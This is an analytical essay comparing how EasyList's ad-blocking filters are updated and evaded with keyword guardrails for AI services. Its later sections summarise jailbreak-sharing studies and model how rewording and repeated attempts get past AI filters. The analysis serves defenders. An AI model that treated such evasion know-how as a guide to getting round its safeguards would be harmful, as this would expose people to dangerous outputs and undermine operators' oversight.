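Update delays may matter less than expected on large sites. In July 2025, the researchers tested the first Manifest V3 version of uBlock Origin's extension, released in 2022, and found that it blocked as many ads and trackers as the Manifest V2 version. If it was still using the rules from its original package, those rules were almost three years old. Most of the blocking on these sites may therefore come from entries that rarely need to change. A user who has just reported a new ad still has to wait for the update, though.

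### A delay budget

Let c be the average time from a report to a correction, and T the time between refreshes. The average time from the report until a user's copy contains the correction is

c + T/2

The second term is half the interval because corrections arrive at random points between two refreshes. For missed ads, Alrizah and colleagues' average correction time was 6.05 days, so with a four-day interval the total is about 8 days. For wrong blocks, the correction took 2.09 days and the total is about 4. The table shows how much an operator could save:

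| Arrangement | Missed ad, days | Wrong block, days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refresh every four days | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Refresh every day | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Refresh every four days, correct twice as fast | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Refresh every day, correct twice as fast | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Halving the correction time saves three days for missed ads, twice as much as refreshing the lists daily, but daily refreshes save more for wrong blocks. The weighted averages of 4.5 and 2.5 days lead to the same conclusion.

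A daily refresh is probably the easier improvement, since the editors only have to change one number and find a way to pay for four times as many downloads. They would need more volunteers or better tools to fix reported problems twice as fast.

Both savings are small compared with the time it takes for anybody to complain, which was over a month for more than half the websites where something was wrongly blocked. Better testing could therefore save more time than either. The budget also assumes that users turn on their computers every day and that updates don't have to wait for a store review.

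When a new entry is itself a mistake, a long update interval delays its arrival as well as its removal. Suppose the editors withdraw a bad entry six hours after publishing it. With a four-day interval, about 6% of copies refresh during those six hours, and each keeps the entry for four days. With a one-day interval, 25% of copies pick it up and keep it for one day. Averaged over all users, the bad entry is active for six hours in both cases.

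More frequent refreshes spread a bad new entry to more people without reducing the total time that users spend with it. A longer interval between refreshes gives the editors some time to hear the first complaints before most users have the entry, but the few who got it early keep it for longer.

### Hosted, copied and self-run AI filters

Many AI companies run their guardrails on their own servers, so a correction to the list applies to every user's next request and T is practically zero. For missed ads under a four-day interval, that would remove two of the eight days. The company still has to notice and correct the problem, which is usually the slower part.

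A bad entry on a hosted list also affects everyone immediately. The company can limit the damage by first recording what a new entry would have blocked, without blocking anything, and then applying it to a small share of traffic. The filter that wrongly stopped about 10,000 requests a day would have stopped only about 100 a day in a trial on 1% of traffic, which is enough for someone to spot the mistake. The company may reasonably skip the trial for an entry against something very dangerous, since every hour of testing leaves most users' requests unfiltered.

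Rules that other companies copy are more like EasyList. Microsoft's toolkit copies Agent Threat Rules only once a week, which adds 3.5 days on average and seven at most. A business that uses the toolkit may then have to install an update of its own. If it did so once a month, the average delay after a correction would be

7/2 + 30/2 = 18.5 days

This would fall to 15.5 days if Microsoft fetched updates daily, or to 7 days if the business installed them weekly. It is usually best to shorten the longest interval in the chain.

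Other organisations have merged a set of ATR rules into their products, according to Help Net Security. Any that haven't set up automatic updates will keep that version until somebody merges a newer one. If ATR's maintainers retire an entry because it blocks harmless text, products with the old version will keep blocking that text. Buyers should ask which version of a list a product contains, when it last changed and whether deletions arrive as reliably as additions.

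A company that copies rules automatically should test each new set on its own harmless traffic and keep the previous version ready so it can switch back without waiting for the maintainers.

The law may also set an update schedule. Providers in China have to consider a security standard for generative AI services, first published as TC260-003 and later as the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. They should take any requirements for the size of a keyword list, or how often to update it, from the current text, not from summaries of the earlier one. A fixed schedule is a weak guarantee of quality, because a provider can meet it by adding a few trivial words without answering a serious report.

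Updates are hardest to deliver to models that people download and run on their own computers. The developer can publish a better guardrail, but the user decides whether to install it and can usually remove the old one. Google could disable old extensions because Chrome updates itself, but a developer cannot change a model file after someone downloads it.

A business that runs such a model for its customers has good reasons to keep the filter current, and can subscribe to a list much as an ad blocker does. But a person who downloads a model to get dangerous answers does not want a filter. EasyList never had this problem, because people who install an ad blocker want it to work. The developer of a self-run model has to rely mainly on steps it took before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

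## How advertisers and AI users respond to being listed

EasyList is public, so an advertiser can read a new entry as soon as the editors publish it, often before most ad blockers have downloaded it. If the entry blocks its ads, the advertiser can change the ads' address or page code until the entry no longer matches. It can also leave the ads blocked, since many visitors don't use ad blockers.

Most advertisers seem to accept it. A few respond so persistently that they account for most of the ad-server domains on the list.

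### Finding the same file at a new address

To find advertisers evading filter list entries, Snyder and colleagues looked for old ads at new addresses, because new ads appear all the time and a new address alone does not show evasion. During their 74-day crawl of 10,000 websites, they calculated a hash of every file the browser received. If an entry blocked a file at one address and a file with the same hash arrived from another, the advertiser had probably moved it.

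The researchers considered only entries that editors added during the crawl and kept for at least 14 days. They ignored files smaller than 50 KB, because unrelated sites often use identical small files, such as common logos. They found four kinds of change:

| What changed | Times | Entry that stopped matching | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The domain | 1,612 | `\|\|betrad.com^$third-party` | c.betrad.com became c.evidon.com |
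| Image dimensions disappeared from the address | 176 | `_160x600_` | A lottery banner lost "160x600" from its address |
| The file moved to the visited site's own domain | 84 | `\|\|turner.com^*/ads/` | ssl.cdn.turner.com became cdn.cnn.com |
| An ad keyword disappeared from the address | 73 | `/images/ad/*` | /images/ad/ became /images/gen/ |

Some of the 1,612 domain changes may not be evasions. In 499 of them, a file moved from one Google domain, pagead2.googlesyndication.com, to another, google.com, and Google may deliver it from both. The example in the table is also doubtful, because "betrad" comes from Better Advertising, an earlier name of the company Evidon. By contrast, the 185 moves from cs03.etcodes.com to cs03.et-cod.com look deliberate, since there is little other reason to register a near copy of one's own domain.

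The method also misses evasions in which the advertiser edits the file as well as moving it, because the hashes no longer match.

Snyder and colleagues then tested whether advertisers in general were evading the list by moving their files to unlisted addresses. If they were, ad blockers would stop a newly listed file less and less often over time. The researchers found no such decline in the two weeks after listing, and no statistically significant reaction among advertisers as a whole. However, two weeks is a short time, and the result rests on a small part of the list, because only 208 of the 2,202 rules added during the crawl matched anything.

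They suggest several reasons why evasion is unattractive. Many websites have the ad server's address written into their code, so changing the address breaks their ads until somebody updates the code. Browsers keep copies of files they have already downloaded, but a file at a new address has to be sent again, which costs the advertiser money. An elaborate evasion may also fail because the user's browser ultimately controls what it loads and displays.

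### The networks that kept buying domains

The number of ad-server domains and numeric addresses on EasyList grew from 505 in 2009 to 15,500 in January 2019, according to Alrizah and colleagues. More than half of this growth came from one network, PopAds, which accounted for 8,541 of the domains, rather than from the industry as a whole. EasyList's editors first listed a PopAds domain in September 2016, so they must have added about ten of the network's domains a day on average.

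Six other networks had between 47 and 910 domains each. The study's text attributes about 20% of the listed domains to the seven networks combined, but the counts in its table add up to about two thirds. The growth of the list is therefore weak evidence of how many advertisers were evading it.

The researchers used traffic estimates from Alexa, a company that ranked websites by popularity, to study how listing affected 6,903 ad-server domains. For 52% of them, traffic disappeared within three days of listing. Of those domains, 84% had been in use for less than a day when the editors listed them. Some ad networks generated domain names at random, and EasyList's editors and Adblock Plus developers ran programs that checked certain websites for new ones.

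The 52% may overstate EasyList's success. Blocking alone can't explain why the traffic disappeared, because people without an ad blocker would have continued to load the ads. The networks probably abandoned each domain once it was listed and moved to the next, so even when an entry worked, the ads may have been back on another domain the same day.

For 1,400 domains, the researchers compared 30 traffic records from before the listing with 30 from after it. The difference was statistically significant for only 61%. The other 39% may still have been blocked. If 15% of a server's visitors use EasyList, perfect blocking reduces its traffic by 15%, which normal daily variation could hide.

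### Changing the page instead of the address

Advertisers can also rename the page elements that hiding rules match. Alrizah and colleagues looked for versions of EasyList in which the editors removed one element name and added another for the same website. They found 553 such replacements, with an average delay of 10.3 days. These are only the changes the editors noticed. EasyList had no automatic way to follow a renamed element, so somebody usually had to report the ad again.

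Here too, a single company was responsible for most of the activity. Clients of the ad network Yavli made up 88% of the 311 websites that renamed elements and nearly half of the 644 that changed the path in an ad's address.

A site can give its page elements new random names on every visit, which makes it pointless for filter list editors to keep updating the names in their rules. Facebook was the most prominent site to do this. The editors responded with a new kind of rule that hides an element based on what it contains, such as a link with the word "ad". Advertisers can't change that label as easily as an element's name, because readers are supposed to see the label.

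Sometimes a new list entry can't block an ad until developers change the ad blocker. The network Uponit delivered ads through WebRTC, a browser feature intended for video calls. In May 2018 EasyList and Adblock Plus began to block these ads, and the editors listed 139 ad-server domains that used the method, nearly all of them Uponit's. Similarly, when an AI product starts to accept pictures or speech, adding entries to a text-only filter won't cover them.

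### Trackers disguised as part of the site

The technique called CNAME cloaking makes a tracking company's server look like part of the website. It uses the domain name system, which translates names such as cnn.com into the numeric addresses of computers. A CNAME record in this system makes one name an alias for another. Suppose a shop at shop.example creates this alias:

`stats.shop.example → shop.tracker.example`

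A page on the shop's website requests a file from stats.shop.example. The browser looks up the name, finds the alias and connects to the tracking company's computer. The request contains only the shop's name, so it does not match the entry `||tracker.example^` or entries limited to third parties.

An ad blocker can defeat this by looking up the alias and checking the hidden name against the list. Firefox lets extensions do this, and uBlock Origin does. Chrome does not let ordinary extensions do it, so its users depend on editors to list each disguised name separately. That takes far more entries, because every client of the tracking company can choose a different name.

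Some of the 84 moves to a site's own domain may have been of this kind. In 23 of them, the file moved from one subdomain of the visited site to another, such as from ads.shop.example to media.shop.example. The researchers compared only files and addresses, so they couldn't tell whether the new name was an alias.

To use this disguise, the shop's owner has to change the domain's settings and trust the tracking company more than before, because the browser may now send that company cookies meant for the shop, including ones that keep customers logged in. Looking up the alias does not help when the shop's own server collects the data and forwards it, because the browser never contacts the tracking company. The Google Analytics arrangement that largely escaped EasyPrivacy on customised sites works this way.

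### Scripts that detect ad blockers

A website can check for ad blockers instead of hiding its ads from them. The usual method is to set bait, such as a harmless file with a name like "ads.js". If the page requests the file and it does not arrive, the visitor probably has an ad blocker. The bait can also be an empty box with a name typical of ads. If the box's height is zero, something has hidden it. The site can then ask the visitor to switch off the blocker, refuse to show the article or send the visitor elsewhere. Snyder and colleagues cite a finding that 8.7% of popular sites had used such scripts at some point.

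List editors can block the script that does the checking. They can also add an exception that lets the bait load, so the script finds nothing wrong.

Researchers measured the delays in 2017 by applying old versions of two sets of rules to archived copies of the 5,000 most popular websites. The EasyList project maintained one set, and a developer known as reek maintained the other, called Anti-Adblock Killer.

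| | EasyList project | Anti-Adblock Killer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripts with a matching rule within 100 days of appearing on a site | 82% | 32% |
| Scripts with a matching rule before they appeared on the site | 42% | 23% |
| Websites matched in July 2016 | 16 | 331 |

EasyList looks much faster, but the last row shows that its percentages come from very few websites. The slower list matched about 20 times as many. An operator who reported only the delay would be judging the list only on the cases it caught. The slower list's count of 331 may be too high, since some of the matching scripts came from companies such as Histats, whose main business is counting visitors.

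More than 98% of the websites that Anti-Adblock Killer matched used a script from an outside company. A broad rule for such a company can therefore work on websites that adopt its script after the rule is written.

### How advertisers used the exceptions

The exceptions that let baits load also gave advertisers something to exploit. In January 2014 EasyList's editors added this one:

`@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`

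Filter-list maintainers wrote an exception meant to allow a file called adframe.js on one adult website. In November 2016 they discovered that the *Jerusalem Post* website was using the exception for its own ads, which came from an address that began with redtube.com.umamdmo.com and ended with /adframe.js.

The real domain there is umamdmo.com, because the owner of a domain can put any text in front of it. The address nevertheless begins with "redtube.com", the asterisk accepts everything in the middle, and the required file name appears at the end. A caret, which marks the end of a domain name, would have prevented the match:

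`@@||redtube.com^*/adframe.js`

One missing character left the exception open to abuse for 34 months. Nobody seems to know when the abuse began, so the ads may have been getting through for much less time.

An exception can also become dangerous even if the editors wrote it correctly. They allowed shackvideo.com in November 2010. The domain's registration expired in May 2016, and a website then used the name to deliver ads. The editors removed the exception in January 2017. An expired domain is especially valuable to an advertiser if popular ad blockers still allow it.

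According to Alrizah and colleagues, some websites defended against ad blockers by linking their ads to ordinary content, so that blocking the ads would also remove the content and break the page. The filter list's editors would then have to choose between restoring the ads and leaving the site unusable.

EasyList's editors can't see how often an exception applies on users' computers. The operator of a hosted AI filter can, and should look at examples whenever an exception's use suddenly rises. If a hospital's exception for questions about lethal doses normally applies 50 times a day and one day applies 5,000 times, somebody has probably found a way to exploit it.

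### YouTube and Facebook in 2026

EasyList's forum received 201 reports of missed ads on YouTube between 2009 and 2018, more than for any other website. YouTube now pressures users as well as changing how it delivers ads. According to Adblock (2026), a Swedish website about ad blocking, YouTube tells users on a help page that blocking ads breaks its terms and that it may stop their videos. Users can allow ads on YouTube, pay for a subscription, or keep the blocker and expect interruptions.

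But more advertising also gives people a reason to install an ad blocker. In *YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge. Are you affected?*, Siddiqui (2026) collected complaints about three ads in a row and interruptions every three to four minutes. Many users were considering a paid subscription or an ad blocker. Posts from annoyed people don't show how common the problem was, though. Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's browser began to block YouTube ads by default on iPhones, Windows and Macs in the same month. The browser uses uBlock Origin's filter lists, so its users now also depend on how quickly the volunteers who maintain them respond to YouTube.

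No one seems to have published a measurement of that delay. The 10.3-day figure for renamed page elements comes from research published in 2019 and mostly concerns Yavli's clients, so it is a poor guide to YouTube today.

A video service can also join the ad to the video on its own server, so that both arrive as one stream. Blocking the stream's address would then block the video too. The ad blocker would instead have to work out which seconds are advertising and skip them, which is closer to judging content than to matching an address.

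YouTube and Facebook avoid most of the obstacles that discourage ordinary advertisers from evading filter lists. They control the page, the ads and the servers, so they can change all three at once without persuading thousands of independent websites to update their code. Facebook had this advantage when uBlock Origin's volunteers gave up on blocking its ads in August 2026.

### What evasion costs an advertiser and an AI user

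When an AI filter blocks a request, the user is in one respect even better placed than Facebook to get around the block, because they only have to change a few words.

| | Advertiser on a list | Person with a blocked request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has to change | A domain, page code or both | The wording |
| Direct cost | A yearly fee for each new domain | Nearly nothing |
| Who else has to act | Websites that carry the ads | Nobody |
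| When the result is visible | After ad blockers update, often days later | Within seconds |
| What counts as success | Ads reach many people every day | One useful answer |
| Main risk | The editors list the new domain too | The provider closes the account |

Even the advertiser's costs can be modest, as the ad network PopAds shows. If a domain costs $10 a year, its 8,541 domains would have cost about $85,000 over 28 months, or about $3,000 a month. A small website couldn't afford that, but a network can split the expense among its clients. Getting each new address onto the clients' pages is a larger obstacle, but a network can automate it.

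The most important difference is probably that an advertiser has to keep getting past a filter, while a person who wants dangerous instructions needs to get past it only once. An advertiser that evades EasyList for one afternoon earns very little, but the person keeps the instructions even if an entry is added the next day.

Repeated attempts therefore matter much more for AI filters. If a filter has recall r on each rewording, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

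1 − r^k

| Recall on each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

With 95% recall, somebody who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding. Stopping that person after five attempts reduces the chance to 23%, almost as much as raising recall to 99% would. Limiting attempts may also be easier, because it doesn't require better entries.

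Real attempts are not independent. An entry that catches one wording will often catch the next, but people also learn from each refusal how to evade the filter. A request that gets past the filter may still fail because the model refuses it. Account limits can also cause harm, since a nurse who is wrongly refused will naturally rephrase the question and could reach the limit. An operator should reserve these limits for the most dangerous subjects and have a person review them.

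### How people shared jailbreaks in 2023

The best early record of such behaviour is JailbreakHub. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Users labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

The researchers tested some of these prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. Five worked more than 95% of the time on both, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. A working jailbreak could therefore stay public for months, but this doesn't show that anyone was revising it to get past filters. There was little need to, since prompts from the most widely shared families succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67% on the June version.

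The November version reduced this to 10%. It also refused harmless questions, such as simple arithmetic, when they came with one of the old prompts. The researchers therefore suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. If so, this is the study's closest parallel to adding an ad server to EasyList.

Light rewording undid part of the improvement. The best success rate for any prompt rose from 48% to as much as 86%, and fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to outperform the original prompt. However, the researchers did this rewording themselves, and they stopped collecting prompts in December 2023, too soon to see whether ordinary users would do the same.

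Most accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 of 803, shared only one. But 28 accounts refined and shared prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active published 36 over 250 days. The researchers grouped the prompts into 131 families by similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts on average.

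Some users tried to delay detection by keeping prompts private. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Discord users asked others not to post the prompts publicly. Advertisers can't keep their ads private, because an ad has to be shown to strangers, any of whom may report it.

### What later research found

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how one popular jailbreak replaces another, which is one reason a detector becomes less accurate if nobody updates it. Its popularity figures are partly simulated, because the researchers did not observe which working prompts people chose and assumed that the choices followed votes on a sharing website.

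A much larger study challenges the idea of an arms race. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined 2.2 million conversations from six collections. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and how predictable the text was. To describe each difference they used Cliff's delta:

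δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Delta compares the values of random texts from two groups, and zero means that neither group tends to have higher values. The average delta over 36 comparisons was 0.016, which is negligible. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20. If there were no ties, the successful jailbreak would be longer than the ordinary text in 60% of pairs.

Users' messages did not become noticeably more complex or toxic over time, but the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models. Creo and colleagues conclude that everyday users can only get so good at evading defences, and that defences can improve beyond that level.

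The definition of a jailbreak makes this conclusion much weaker. The researchers counted a conversation as an attempt if software scored the user's text above a toxicity threshold, and as a success if the reply was toxic too. An insult could therefore count as a jailbreak, while a polite request for dangerous instructions would count as normal. Users who learned to disguise their requests would disappear from the data, and that is the adaptation an editor needs to know about. The trend over time also comes from a single collection, WildChat.

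A person can get past a filter by replacing one simple wording with another, just as PopAds replaced one ordinary domain with another, so complexity is not quite the right measure.

### Do most misusers bother to adapt?

There are good reasons to think most do not. Nearly four fifths of the accounts in JailbreakHub shared only one jailbreak, even though sharing a prompt takes more interest than using one. Most advertisers did not visibly respond to EasyList, although they had money at stake. Many people who make a forbidden request are probably curious or bored. If the bank's chatbot refuses to give a betting tip, the customer can find one in a newspaper faster than by trying to get past the filter.

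*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) offers weaker support. In two large collections of chats, users tended to respond to poor answers rather than to refusals. But only about 2.5% of the answers in one collection and fewer than 1% in the other were refusals, so users had few refusals to complain about. The researchers also found users who praised a model to encourage it to help with harmful tasks, which suggests that some misusers put effort into getting that help.

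Most people don't have to adapt to a list themselves. One Reddit group for sharing jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months. If 28 persistent people keep producing new prompts, thousands of others can copy them without any skill or patience. PopAds likewise adapted for its clients, who didn't need to know anything about filter lists. Shen and colleagues also used a language model for some of their rewording, so even the people who produce new prompts no longer have to do it all by hand.

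The people most willing to persist may also be the most dangerous. Suppose 95 of 100 misusers give up after one refusal and five continue until they succeed. If the 95 were only curious and the five wanted to hurt somebody, the filter has prevented very little harm despite stopping most misusers.

Probably most misusers give up or copy someone else, and a small minority adapts. But all of these data on AI users come from 2024 or earlier, and both the models and their users' habits have changed a great deal since then. A list that stops most misusers is already useful for filtering swearing or betting tips. For weapons, the operator should judge the filter by how well it stops people who keep trying, and assume that any jailbreak that works will soon be available to others.

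An operator can also measure adaptation in its own records, as far as its privacy rules allow. It can check how often an account sends a request with a similar meaning within an hour of a refusal, and how often that second request gets through. Matching hashes, as Snyder and colleagues did, would not work for reworded requests. The operator should also count these attempts for the weeks before the new entry, because people rephrase questions for innocent reasons too. If the share of second attempts that succeed rises in the weeks after the entry is added, people are probably learning to get around it.

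## Measuring staleness in ad-blocking lists and removing dead entries

When an ad network abandons a domain that EasyList blocks, the entry stays on the list until an editor deletes it. PopAds alone used more than 8,500 domains, so a list can collect many of these dead entries. Meanwhile, ads from the network's next domain get through until somebody reports them. Both problems make a list stale, but an editor has to measure and fix them differently.

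### Dead entries and misses

To look for dead entries, a researcher runs the list against a sample of the web and counts the entries that match nothing:

idle share = entries that matched nothing / entries tested

To measure misses, the researcher also needs a separate way to recognise ads, such as a person or a classifier, because a missed ad does not show up among the list's matches:

miss rate = ads that no entry matched / all ads in the sample

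A list may catch nearly every ad even if 90 of its 100 entries are idle, and it may miss half the ads even if none are. Deleting dead entries makes a list smaller and faster to check but doesn't help it catch more ads.

An idle entry is not necessarily dead, because its target may be on a website the researcher didn't visit. This matters because the best-known figure about stale ad-blocking lists is a count of idle entries.

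### The 2018 crawl

The figure comes from a 74-day crawl by Snyder and colleagues, from 24 July to 5 October 2018. They chose Alexa's 5,000 most popular websites and another 5,000 at random from the rest of its top million. Every day a program opened each home page and a few linked pages in Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. It spent 30 seconds on each page, according to the team's slides. About 400 of the sites never responded.

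The browser blocked nothing during these visits. It recorded the address, type, size and hash of every file a page requested. The researchers then used Brave's filtering software to compare the addresses with that day's version of EasyList, and noted which rules matched.

They left out element-hiding rules, which do not protect privacy and whose matches change as people use a page. The results therefore cover only a little more than half of the list.

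Over the whole crawl, 4,038 network rules and exceptions (9.84% of the total) matched at least one request, and the other 90.16% never matched. On an average day, 5.14% matched. EasyList's editors added 2,202 such rules during the crawl, or 29.8 a day.

The paper's page counts are inconsistent. It reports a total of 3,260,479 pages, but its average of 29,776 a day over 74 days gives only 2.2 million. The discrepancy does not affect the share of idle rules, but it does affect any rate per page. If the lower total is right, the `.com/ads/` entry matched about once every 2.9 pages rather than every 4.4.

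Brave's *The Mounting Cost of Stale Ad Blocking Rules* describes an earlier one-day crawl by the same group. Across 8,085 sites, 3,268 of 39,198 rules (8.3%) matched, and 201 rules did 90% of the blocking. It is unclear why this match rate was higher than the 5.14% on an average day of the longer crawl. But the longer crawl's total reached only 9.84% after 74 days, so returning to the same sites seems to reveal few additional matching rules.

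### Is 90% of EasyList stale?

*SoK*, the 2025 survey of web tracking, cites the figure as evidence that filter lists accumulate stale entries. *Agentic AI* says more cautiously that the rules went unused in typical browsing. The more cautious claim is better because the crawl's data are inconsistent with most of these rules having slowly gone out of date.

Of the rules that editors added during the crawl, 9.45% matched at least once, compared with 9.84% of older rules. If most unmatched rules had simply gone stale, the new ones should have matched much more often, since somebody had presumably seen an ad shortly before an editor wrote each one.

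A likely reason is that many rules apply to a single website that the crawl never visited. The researchers sampled 5,000 of the 995,000 less popular sites in Alexa's top million, so any one of those sites had about a one in 200 chance of being included. The program also didn't log in or click on anything, and it used Amazon's servers in the United States, which some websites block. A rule for an ad that appears only to logged-in users in Canada, for example, wouldn't have been triggered.

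Some of the new rules may have become obsolete within days, though, because some ad networks abandon a domain soon after it is listed. The comparison is good evidence against slow ageing as the main cause of idle rules, but it can't rule out that many rules became obsolete soon after they were added.

Nor can the crawl provide a reliable count of dead rules. Let v be the share of live rules that a crawl like this one would match, and d the share of old rules that are dead. Since 9.84% of the old rules matched,

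(1 − d)v = 0.0984

About 2% of the old rules were dead if v is 10%, 18% if v is 12%, and 51% if v is 20%. The new rules suggest that v is 9.45%, which would mean that none of the old rules were dead. But the new rules were on the list for only about half of the crawl on average, so v is probably higher. The dead share could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to half.

Age made a bigger difference to how often rules matched. Among rules that matched at all, old ones matched 6.14 times a day on average and new ones 0.65 times. Much of this gap comes from one rule, `.com/ads/`, which matched about 10,000 times a day. That would account for 2.6 of the 6.14 if the average covers the roughly 3,830 old rules that matched. Without it, the old rules would still have matched about five times as often as the new ones. This makes sense because editors had already dealt with the most common ads,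 leaving mostly rare ones for new rules.

### Measurements since 2020

Nobody seems to have repeated the long crawl, but Böttger and colleagues ran a broader one for their study of regional lists. They took the 10,000 most popular sites in each of nine places, including the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and visited up to 16 pages on each site with a program that scrolled and moved the mouse. They loaded 1.8 million pages and compared the requests with EasyList and eight regional lists from May 2024.

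About 6.7% of the rules (8,163 of 122,548) matched at least one request. The share was 6% for EasyList alone, and the regional lists ranged from 0.7% for the Indian list to 13.6% for the Japanese one. As in the earlier studies, a few rules accounted for most of the matches. The top 100 covered 80% of the matching requests, and the top 1,000 covered 99%.

The researchers present this as a replication of the 90% figure, and the general pattern looks similar. The exact percentages are harder to trust because one problem could make them too high and another could make them too low.

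The nine lists had 143,654 distinct rules, so the count of 122,548 leaves out only about 21,000. EasyList alone had more than 31,000 hiding rules in 2019. The count therefore probably still includes some hiding rules, which can't match a request, and this would make the share of used rules look too low.

On the other hand, the software may have matched some rules far too often. The study reports that this rule from the Chinese list matched requests to 17,275 domains:

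`.gif|$domain=7mshipin.org|viidii.info`

The rule is valid and should apply only on the two websites it names, though the researchers call it a mistake by the list's editors. An Indian rule with a similar limit also matched thousands of domains. The more likely explanation is that the researchers' program did not pass the name of the visited site to the filtering software, which then ignored such limits. In that case, some rules counted as used would have matched nothing in a real browser.

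Böttger and colleagues measured tracking requests that filter lists miss in their 2026 study of trackers that run through a website's own domain. Their 181 new rules caught 5,482 (63%) of the tracking requests in a test set, while EasyList and EasyPrivacy caught none. Pruning EasyList would not have improved that result. The zero applies only to this test set, since EasyPrivacy did much better in *SST-Guard*.

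The number of updates is a poor substitute for either measurement. In the study of regional lists, the number of requests a list blocked did not correlate significantly with its number of changes or contributors. The study covered so few lists that it could have missed a moderate effect.

### How long entries stay on the list

Snyder and colleagues also used EasyList's history to calculate how long rules lasted before editors removed them. The median was 3.8 years, but that excludes most rules, which were still on the list when the study ended.

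Suppose editors add ten entries on the same day and remove four of them, after one, three, four and six years. The other six are still on the list after eight years. The median life of the removed entries is 3.5 years, but the median for all ten is more than eight years.

A list's operator can include the surviving entries by calculating the share that remains after each year. If nᵢ entries reach the start of year i and editors remove rᵢ of them during that year, the share still on the list after t years is

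S(t) = (1 − r₁/n₁)(1 − r₂/n₂) … (1 − rₜ/nₜ)

An entry only two years old contributes to the first two terms and then drops out of the calculation. This is a simple form of the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

Even a correct median would measure how long entries stay on the list, not how long they are useful. A rule that editors removed after four years may have been useful for only the first week.

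### Three counts of additions and removals

Studies of how many rules editors add and remove give very different totals:

| Study | Period | How it counted | Added | Removed | Removed per 100 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snyder and colleagues | About nine years to 2019 | Day by day | 124,615 | 52,146 | 42 |
| Alrizah and colleagues | 2009 to 2018 | Version by version | 534,020 | 448,479 | 84 |
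| Böttger and colleagues | 2023 to 2024, average for several lists | Change by change | 31,072 | 26,771 | 86 |

Suppose an editor adds a rule at 9 am, withdraws it at 11 am because it breaks a page, and publishes a narrower version at 3 pm. Counting every change gives two additions and one removal, while comparing the list at the end of each day gives only one addition. Snyder and colleagues chose the daily comparison because counting every change exaggerated the totals. Alrizah and colleagues tried to remove duplicates and pure reorganisation, but their totals still include some rules that editors added and removed more than once.

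The lower count is better for measuring growth. Its additions minus removals come to 72,469, close to the list's actual increase of about 70,000, while the higher count's come to 85,541. But the higher count is a better guide to the editors' workload. It includes about 162 additions a day, compared with 38 in the lower count.

The high ratio of removals to additions in the last row of the table seems to be mostly a result of the counting method, since Alrizah and colleagues found a similar ratio. It may not mean that editors now remove old rules almost as fast as they add new ones. Editors do sometimes shorten EasyList. It fell from 71,217 rules in February 2019 to about 69,000 in May 2020, according to Snyder and colleagues' slides. Böttger and colleagues found that it had 74,564 by May 2024.

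### Finding dead entries

Brave points out that the benefit of a new rule is easier to measure than the harm of removing an old one. An editor can see an ad disappear after adding a rule, but learns that a deletion did harm only if an ad returns and somebody complains.

The safest entries to delete are those for domains that no longer exist. AdGuard's *Dead Domains Linter*, a program that Ecosyste.ms dates to January 2024, finds these entries automatically. It compares the domains in a list with all the domains visited in the past 24 hours by the more than 100 million users of AdGuard's domain name service. A rarely visited domain may be missing from that record, so the program then looks up each missing domain directly.

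An editor can let the program change the list immediately, approve each change, or export the suspected domains and review them first. The program can also turn a dead rule into a comment, which ad blockers ignore but an editor can easily restore. AdGuard suggests skipping the direct lookup if a list has few dead domains, because AdGuard's policy excludes unpopular websites, but editors of lists that cover small sites should keep the lookup.

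The check misses some dead entries. A domain that now shows only a "for sale" page still exists, so the program will not report it. The program also can't detect that an advertiser has renamed a folder, or check a keyword rule that names no domain. If a rule applies on several websites and one closes, the editor should delete only that website's name from the rule. Removing the last name but keeping the rule would be worse than doing nothing, because a rule such as `/banner/*` would then apply on every website.

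Maintainers should check exception rules first. An outdated blocking rule does little harm, but an advertiser can buy an expired domain that an exception still allows, as happened with shackvideo.com.

Some entries are redundant rather than dead. If a list blocks all of example.com, a separate rule for ads.example.com adds nothing. Adblock Plus's *Find useless filters* tool removes such rules, although it can't evaluate hiding rules or decide whether a regular expression is redundant. Editors should keep a record of the rules they remove, because a narrow rule becomes useful again if the broad one is later withdrawn.

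For entries that are neither redundant nor tied to an expired domain, an editor needs evidence of use. Adblock Plus's developers made two plans to collect it. In the later one, sergz (2016), in *[meta] Find dead filters using crawler*, proposed visiting a list of web pages automatically and recording every rule that matched. The dead rules would then be

Dead = All rules − Rules that matched

A developer rejected the plan in November 2017, along with a group of other old requests, because the software they concerned no longer worked with Firefox. Nobody had judged the idea itself. But the 2018 crawl shows that the plan was flawed, because it would have declared about 90% of EasyList's network rules dead, including nine in ten of those less than 74 days old.

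The earlier plan, by trev (2014), in *[meta] Filter Hit Statistics Tool*, was to ask users for anonymous counts of which rules matched. The code spent more than three years in review and became obsolete before anyone released it. Other companies collect such data from users who agree. AdGuard uses it to find and remove rules that no longer match anything, according to its *Tracking filter rules statistics*, and AdBlock also records which rules blocked or hid something.

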